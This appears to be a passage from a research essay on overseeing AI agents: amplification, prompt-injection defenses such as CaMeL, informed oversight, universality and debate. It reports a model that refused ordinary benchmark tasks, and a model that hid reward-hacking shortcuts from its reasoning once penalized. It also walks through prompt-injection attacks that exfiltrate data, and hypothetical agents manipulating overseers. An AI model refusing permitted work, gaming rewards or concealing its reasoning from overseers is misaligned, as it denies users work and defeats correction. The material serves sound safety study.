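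Recognizing images raises the same issue. Christiano had tried a game in which two people argue about what a picture contains. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels, which the judge may check. He found the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested to him that amplification could classify images by reversing the steps. Wei Dai thought this would work only if people could say how the categories differ. Most people can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people they know but may be unable to describe the difference.

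### Christiano's answer to the loss

Christiano accepted that some of these skills can't be split but proposed splitting tasks anyway. Translations then get worse with each round of amplification, and eventually the agent may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, the scheme replaces the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to, say, the billion most common queries.

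Christiano thought this loss of capability might be acceptable if enough copies of the impoverished overseer could still build up arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. The group wouldn't need to know French, as long as it could work out how to learn it from books, recordings and human translators. The agent could then store what it had learned in a form that no single copy has to understand as a whole, much as an ordinary network stores knowledge in its weights. However, outside sources may contain attacks. He said his proposal doesn't remove this problem but may separate it from the problem of training the agent.

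If the impoverished overseer is good enough, its table of responses is a small, complete "core" for reasoning. Such a core must exist if people can reason about anything at all, since a person can ask only a limited number of questions in a lifetime, but finding a small one is hard. Christiano thought that looking for one might be the most valuable thing MIRI's researchers could do. He estimated about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works, will use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messier one learned from people.

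This answer is most convincing for knowledge like French, because an agent can be safe without it. A group that knows it doesn't understand French can hire a translator or decline the job. The answer is less convincing for anything the group needs in order to use outside sources safely.

### When the lost skill is understanding people

Wei Dai made this objection in 2018, arguing that the skill of being helpful and keeping the user in control, like a translator's skill, may work only on a whole request from a recognizable person in a recognizable situation.

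He described how he tries to be corrigible himself. He forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and interprets the request in that light. He then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's moral values and, above all, the user's control over what happens. Much of this depends on background knowledge and judgment that he can't observe in himself. An overseer who sees only fragments would lose much of it and become too literal, without a sense of what the user wants or when to check.

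Such a system might recover by learning about language and helpfulness from outside, as Christiano proposed for French. Wei Dai objected that the low-level agents would then contribute little beyond following literal instructions, so it was unclear why developers shouldn't use ordinary machine learning to learn the same things. Learning from outside humans also brings back the original choice about how much to show them. Large pieces of a problem may expose them to an attack, which would teach the system a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small pieces don't let them use the knowledge the system needs. He saw no clear way for it to learn corrigibility safely.

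#### Mistakes that leave room for correction

Much of the reply depends on what counts as a failure of corrigibility. Wei Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and finding that it had secretly hacked into his bank, because it didn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it expected the user to correct it, or if it cut back its usual reports to the user. He thought an AI could avoid such deliberate acts much more reliably than every misunderstanding.

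His plan was for the AI to avoid incorrigible behavior first, and to be competent enough that its remaining mistakes tend to get corrected. He thought a reasonably competent AI would avoid hacking the bank, and that even if it did, the mistake wouldn't be severe enough to end the process of correction. He hoped for a core of reasoning that never starts an incorrigible search, however much people amplify it. He didn't expect this core to be good at understanding users or noticing ambiguity at first, but he hoped it would improve as it grew.

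Wei Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. But he pointed out that Christiano's description included helping users make better decisions, which seems to require understanding them about as well as a person does. Christiano said he had meant that the AI should help as well as it can, with no minimum standard, and admitted he had been unclear. He called Wei Dai's argument a reasonable objection but not a decisive one.

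Saunders added that an overseer who sees little while working can still prepare for as long as necessary beforehand. Researchers could write a manual on how splitting up requests goes wrong, train the overseer on it, and test the overseer with difficult cases. Wei Dai found it hard to imagine instructions that would let someone detect a misunderstanding from tiny fragments unless those instructions were, in effect, a program for the person to execute.

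Christiano also expected corrigibility to require more computation. If every copy has to avoid dangerous searches and leave room for the user's corrections, reaching a given level of performance probably takes a larger tree of copies. He hoped the trained agent would need little extra computation, even if its teacher needed much more. But the teacher's computation also adds to the overhead. If working corrigibly made each overseer call use ten times as much computation, the 20% overhead in his earlier example would rise to 110%.

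A literal-minded agent can misunderstand its user without having bad intentions, so it need not be incorrigible. But it may not be competent enough for correction to work. An agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity won't ask about it, so the user has to discover the mistake from the results. And if the agent needs outside experts to become more competent, the choice Wei Dai describes between large and small pieces remains.

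Christiano also considered relying on worst-case training, instead of restricting the overseer, to keep the final agent safe even if its overseer was vulnerable.

### Planners that never read the data

Developers of AI agents now face a similar choice when protecting the agents from prompt injection. Some defenses prevent the model that makes decisions from reading any untrusted material, such as emails or web pages. The designers of these defenses present them as computer security and don't compare them with amplification.

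*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a basic version with two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the task requires an address from a document, the quarantined model finds it and stores it in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool but can't read its contents, so the variable works like a pointer in meta-execution.

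CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is a stricter version. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The planner then writes a complete program for the task before any model opens the data. The data can influence which branch of the program runs, but can't add an action that the planner didn't write.

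CaMeL is less restrictive than a low-bandwidth overseer. Its quarantined model can read a whole document, so it could still translate "I saw her duck" correctly. The system mainly loses the ability to change its plan in response to a document's contents.

#### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams in which one agent gives work to several specialists, and found that a team can be vulnerable even if every member uses CaMeL. In one example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agents that fetched and summarized the data kept to their plans, but the summary then became part of the next agent's instructions. That agent's planner treated the attacker's words as a trusted request and sent the email. A revised version,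 multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planner reads the data.

The table gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each team completed when there was no attack. The tasks involved email, banking, travel and workplace messages. Claude Fable 5 refused many of them, apparently because they resembled a security test, so its figures cover only the 45 it didn't refuse.

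| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. This protection made the weaker models much less capable, with GPT-4.1 losing more than two-thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do. The two strongest models lost much less, but they were also less vulnerable without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, although the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker might do better.

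On a second set of tasks, which involved industrial equipment, CaMeL in each agent lowered the average completion rate by 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With multi-CaMeL, Fable 5 lost about 20 points on these tasks and GPT-5.5 lost only 8, so the loss doesn't shrink steadily as models improve.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some, the need for another step became clear only from a tool's result, and the program had no branch for it. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, which the program used as if it were what had been requested. This resembles the literal-mindedness that Wei Dai predicted, since the planner never saw the evidence that something was wrong.

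Planning without seeing the screen is even harder when an agent operates a computer, because each click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared for many possible screens in advance. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in simpler tests of CaMeL, and roughly half of each program was fallbacks that never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still mislead it without adding any instructions. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan included closing cookie notices.

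#### How much the planner needs to know

Developers can let a small amount of information through, rather than all or none of it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allowed only numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list that people had checked. Of these designs, this is the closest to Saunders's finite set of inputs. A shopping agent, for example, received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review and never saw the text. It succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an agent that read the reviews. An agent that arranged meetings also performed no worse when it saw only a list of proposed times.

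Fixing software was different, because bug reports often contain explanations that don't fit into fixed categories. When the agent received the type of bug and the locations of suspicious code, its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) let through short pieces of ordinary text instead. One agent read the bug report and watched the other work. At each step, it could send the other a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. The table compares the two designs and a version with no communication, all using GPT-5.2.

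| What the working agent learned from the bug report | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by an agent that read the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Type of bug, code locations and other fixed fields | 45.0% | 68.3% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 61.2% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups used different agents and somewhat different sets of bugs. But it suggests that the capability loss depends heavily on which information gets through, and that a little well-chosen text can recover nearly all of it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tool-using tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.9% of tasks with hints of up to 200 characters, compared with 61.9% with no defense and 30.9% with CaMeL. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer planning attempts than its designers did, and they report that CaMeL's original result was about 35%.

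A hundred characters is about 18 words, which falls between Saunders's limits of 10 and 38 words of typical English, so the result is encouraging for low-bandwidth oversight. However, the agent received a new hint at every step, so it could read far more than 18 words over a whole task. Someone also chose those words after reading the entire report, which no copy is allowed to do in meta-execution.

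Free text also gave attackers a way to influence the agent again. None of the fixed attacks on the bug-fixing agent succeeded, but when Hu and colleagues designed attacks to control the hints, 11 of 232 succeeded (4.7%). They ran those 11 cases five more times each and none succeeded again, so voting among several runs might stop most such failures. When they varied the permitted hint length from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

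## What the overseer must know about the agent it trains

An overseer who reads every word of an input can still misjudge the agent's response, because the agent may know something about the response that the overseer doesn't. Suppose an agent is learning to write stories, and an overseer scores them for originality. The agent submits a story copied from an obscure book. The overseer would have to search every published book to notice, so the story gets a high score and training makes copying more likely. Christiano calls this problem informed oversight. The overseer has to learn enough of what the agent knows to judge its actions correctly.

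### Why a smarter overseer can still misjudge an agent

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem for a strong overseer B who trains a weaker agent A. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y). Let U(y) be how good the output really is by B's standards. If A can't predict any error in B's scores, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing U from A's point of view.

In the story example, suppose an original story deserves 9 out of 10 and a copied one deserves 0, but B gives both a 9. A knows whether it copied the story, so when it did, it can predict that B's score will be 9 points too high. B can make this error even if it is far more intelligent than A, because A needs only one book to copy from, while B has to rule out every book A could have used.

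The overseer could give a low score to any action it doesn't understand, which would protect the agent's benignity but sacrifice performance. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent trained this way would never learn them, while a rival trained only on results would. Amplification might eventually uncover the reasons, but by then the rival may rely on still more complicated actions. The rule also leaves unclear how much the overseer must understand, since nearly every action has some consequences that nobody understands.

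### The "X-and-only-X" problem

Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of getting a system with property X, which developers can test for, and no hidden extra Y, which the test would miss, the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes while secretly sending phone signals.

The problem gives careless developers an advantage, because they can train on the test for X and stop, while careful developers must first solve a new basic problem. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this general kind could easily add two years to a project.

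He also asked how quickly the protection offered by imitation disappears as the imitation becomes less exact. An agent that behaves exactly like Christiano, except that it is slightly less intelligent, is still unlikely to hide a transmitter in a puzzle program. But if we know only that people can't tell the agent from a human, it could still differ from one in ways they can't detect.

Christiano described the cause a little differently. Reinforcement learning optimizes the agent only for X, but the resulting agent may itself be pursuing Y, so its actions serve both. His answer has two parts:

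1. A smarter overseer examines each action with access to the agent's internals. For example, developers could train a second network that shares the agent's weights and explains its actions. If the agent uses the fact that certain patterns of memory access emit radio signals, the explaining network can use the same fact, and the overseer can lower the score.
2. Developers search for situations in which the agent would behave badly, or for proof that there are none, using the worst-case techniques described earlier.

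The first part deals with what the agent does during training, and the second with what it might do only later. Christiano thought both were hard, even if amplification works.

### Keeping the overseer ahead of the agent

The overseer has to be stronger than the agent because it must follow the agent's reasons and notice what the agent leaves out. A weaker overseer might be unable to use even a complete explanation. In iterated amplification, the amplification step is meant to provide this extra strength.

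A stronger overseer may still miss a danger that comes from the training process rather than the agent's plans. Training tries many variations and keeps those that score well, so it may settle on a way of thinking that exploits a flaw in the overseer's judgment, even though the agent never thinks about the overseer. Searching the agent for deceptive plans would reveal nothing, so the overseer would also have to know how the agent came to think that way.

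#### One agent as trainee and adviser

The danger is greatest in the single-agent version of the scheme, where the agent A helps set its own rewards and might manipulate them. In effect, the agent at each moment oversees its successor, which starts as a copy of it, so a distortion in one agent's advice can carry over to the next.

A simple calculation, which is not Christiano's, shows how often H would have to work without A to deter this. Suppose manipulation earns A one point whenever H relies on A, and costs it nine points whenever H works independently and notices. If H works independently a fraction s of the time and always notices, manipulation pays only if

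(1 − s) × 1 > s × 9

so independent work in just over 10% of cases is enough to deter it. But if H alone notices only one manipulation in ten, the average penalty falls to 0.9 points, and H has to work independently more than half the time. An older copy of A makes a better assistant than none, but it helps only if it can still recognize what the newer agent is doing.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

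Partial access to an agent's thinking can be worse than it looks if training acts on whatever the overseer sees. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

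Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That keeps the reasoning useful for detecting problems, but developers then can't train directly against the problems they find there.

Informed oversight is supposed to allow this kind of training, since the overseer bases rewards on what it learns about the agent's thinking. If the overseer sees only part of that thinking, an agent can raise its reward by moving a harmful purpose into the part the overseer can't see. The incident suggests that an overseer who knows only most of what the agent knows may not know enough, although it had nothing to do with amplification and involved shortcuts rather than an attempt to harm anyone.

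### Universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. The definition has to cover agents that don't report their knowledge, so it begins with ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation C.

People simply treat the overseer's answer to a question as its belief. To decide what C believes, they may use any reasonable interpretation of what it does. For example, if they assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply a belief about how much a pawn is worth. But the interpretation must not itself do the reasoning needed to reach the belief. A program that always prints "yes" does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it answers correctly when someone asks.

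#### The definition

Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² for the beliefs ascribed to C, and 𝔼 for our own. The overseer's beliefs dominate C's, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

If the overseer dominates the agent, then whatever we learn about their beliefs, our best estimate of X is what we expect the overseer to believe. Suppose the overseer thinks a computer design has a 30% chance of containing a backdoor, and the agent's behavior implies that it puts the chance at 80%. After learning both figures, we should still say 30%, because the overseer has already accounted for everything useful that the agent knows.

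No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers with one, A[C], for each computation C. The resources of A[C] depend on the complexity of C, and it may also be able to inspect C. The family is "ascription universal" if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hopes that A[C] needs only slightly more computation than C, for instance a fixed multiple, because otherwise calling the overseer would take too much computation.

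#### Learning what a poker program knows

One of Christiano's examples is a computation that searches for a program that predicts past results well, then uses that program on new cases. The program it finds might reason from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." To dominate this computation, the overseer has to learn whether to trust that rule.

With invented numbers, suppose the overseer gives the rule a 1% chance at first. If the rule is true, Bob is lying in 90% of the cases where his eyes twitch, and otherwise in 50%. The overseer checks 20 past twitches and finds that Bob was lying in 18. This record is more likely if the rule is true, by a factor of

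(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,570

The odds that the rule is true therefore rise from 1:99 to about 16:1, a probability of 94%. The overseer can now repeat the program's deductions and reach nearly the same conclusions about new hands.

This is easy because the program's rules are in English. A program might instead simulate every atom in a room with Bob in it. The simulation could imply that Bob is angry even though no number in it represents anger, so the overseer would have to find a translation between atoms and emotions. Christiano worried most about methods that work in practice but have no explanation people can understand. He hoped finding a translation for such a method would not be much harder than finding the method itself.

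#### How it would serve both requirements

Suppose a universal overseer gives each action a the reward r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)], its estimate of how good the action is, and the agent chooses a₁ over a₂ because r(a₁) is higher. Universality then implies that we should expect U(a₁) to be higher than U(a₂), even after learning what the agent knows. If the agent knows that a design contains a working backdoor, the overseer knows it too and can give the design a low score.

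The same property helps performance. The overseer doesn't have to reject a surprising action that works, because it also knows the agent's evidence that the action will succeed. If C is the benchmark system, the overseer can use all the information C has.

Universality is a claim about what we should expect, so the overseer may still be wrong if our standards are wrong. It also covers only what a computation knows. An agent that will turn malign when some future signal appears may not know that it will, so developers would still need worst-case training. If training tries a huge number of agents, one may fool the overseer by luck. Christiano's solution is to let the computation C be the entire training process, including the selection among agents.

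He did not think any of the practical versions he described would be universal without further ideas. They included debates in which the debaters share weights with the agent, and teams of copies with tools for interpreting the agent. He also expected to have to restrict the inputs people see. This low-bandwidth oversight complicates the definition of universality, because an overseer who has lost some human knowledge can be universal only from the point of view of someone who also lacks it.

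### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle in experiments on debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge and narrow their disagreement step by step to a claim the judge can check. Amplification also depends on splitting a question into smaller ones, so the obstacle affects it too.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to explain the problem. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors efficiently. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false. The opponent has to choose a range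 to dispute, but neither debater knows which range contains a factor.

If x has 617 digits, we need only consider factors up to its square root, which has about 309 digits. Each round divides the remaining range by ten, so about 308 rounds leave a single number. An opponent who guesses in every round has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of reaching the factor. Both systems can detect that the argument is wrong, but the judge sees only a series of claims that nobody can refute.

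This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. The agent and its opponent both know the right answer, but the method for passing that knowledge to the overseer fails, even if the agent hides nothing it knows. So checking each step isn't enough to make a team of honest, competent copies universal.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats with that subclaim. The prover gains points for correctly predicting which way the estimator's figures are wrong and loses points for incorrect predictions. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's figures.

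In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one range contains a factor but neither system knows which. The estimator says that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that 90% is too low for a randomly chosen claim, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

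The prover can profit only if it knows something about the location that the estimator doesn't, so the estimator can defeat the argument by being honest about its uncertainty.

#### What the theorem promises

The main theorem covers debates with d levels of splitting. If its assumptions hold, a prover who is always right has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. A prover who is right on a fraction a of questions has an expected score of at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η. The estimator can use more computation to make η small, so that a prover gets the highest expected score by answering correctly.

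The most important assumption is stability, which requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. Overturning five of those 20 would leave 15 studies on each side, ending the majority. If the five are chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear. The 100% chance of losing the majority is four times the 25% chance for each study, so ρ = 4.

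A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is much less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and use the debate protocol for claims based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The prover must also be able to answer every subquestion in its argument. If it has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. This lowers performance, but a dishonest prover still can't benefit from an unstable argument.

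#### Practical limits

Stable arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per level, three levels and ρ = 4, developers would see a useful signal after something like 4³ = 64 debates, compared with about 10³ = 1,000 if an opponent had to guess the flaw. But the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments with very few subclaims per level.

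The theorem also shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so developers can't run that procedure, and ordinary training might not find the same strategy. The guarantee holds on average, not for every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle systematic errors in human judgment and debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

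An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three new authors found and fixed. The July 2026 version defines stability using each subclaim's separate probability of being wrong, whereas the original used conditional probabilities.

### How often weaker overseers succeed

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and fitted trends to the results. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a player rated 400 points lower than its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

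The table gives their estimates for overseeing a model 400 points above the starting overseer, using the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

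Success fell further as the gap widened, except in debate, where it stayed near 50%. A judge who flips a coin would also succeed half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks next to the others.

More capable judges became better at judging debates, but more capable debaters did not become better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the overseers because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because those backdoors were harder to detect.

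#### Overseeing in several steps

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The approach fails if any step fails. This example uses their formula with invented ratings. The final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. At equal general ability, the overseer's side has a 400-point advantage in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. With n equal steps, the opponent's advantage at each step is 800/n − 400 points.

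| Steps | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 13% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best, and here it would succeed only 1% of the time.

Iterated amplification is designed to provide such an advantage by having a team with more time oversee a single agent. The overseers in these games had no comparable help and could not look inside their opponents. The opponents followed instructions to deceive, whereas an agent might learn to deceive in training. The low success rates therefore show how much amplification and access to internals would have to add, but they don't show that informed oversight fails. The calculation also treats each step as independent, which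 would be too optimistic if every overseer in the chain had the same blind spot.

### Where the Alignment Research Center took the problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued this line of work, at first under the name "eliciting latent knowledge." Its more recent plan relies less on what people can understand. One ARC researcher describes a hoped-for process in which developers would detect structure in a network as it forms during training, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the network's behavior. They would then estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate.

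The estimate has to be "mechanistic," meaning it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. The researcher's example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and gets 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1. Ordinary sampling would put the overall average at 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts only for the numbers checked, giving 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006.

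Sampling is usually reasonable for natural data, which nobody has optimized to fool the person studying it. But training optimizes a network's weights to produce outputs that look good, so the outputs people have seen may be poor evidence about those they haven't.

ARC wants to watch the training process because inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide its workings this well, an overseer would have to learn about those workings during training. This is a stronger reason for the overseer to know an agent's history as well as its current thoughts.

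The part of ARC's plan closest to X-and-only-X is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the same researcher, nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. In the work on identifying structure, ARC also does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example.

### What each requirement asks of the overseer

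Many of the overseer's tasks look different depending on which requirement they serve.

| Overseer's task | To keep every agent benign | To match the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the agent knows | Recognize hidden harm | Recognize actions that work for unfamiliar reasons |
| Reading inputs | See pieces too small to carry an attack | See enough to use skills that need the whole input |
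| Using helpers | Avoid starting harmful searches, and don't depend on the agent in training | Combine the helpers into something better than any of them |
| Judging arguments | Reject false ones even if nobody can find the flaw | Accept sound ones, including those that need every step |
| Giving feedback | Check often enough to catch rare failures | Keep calls few and cheap enough for low overhead |
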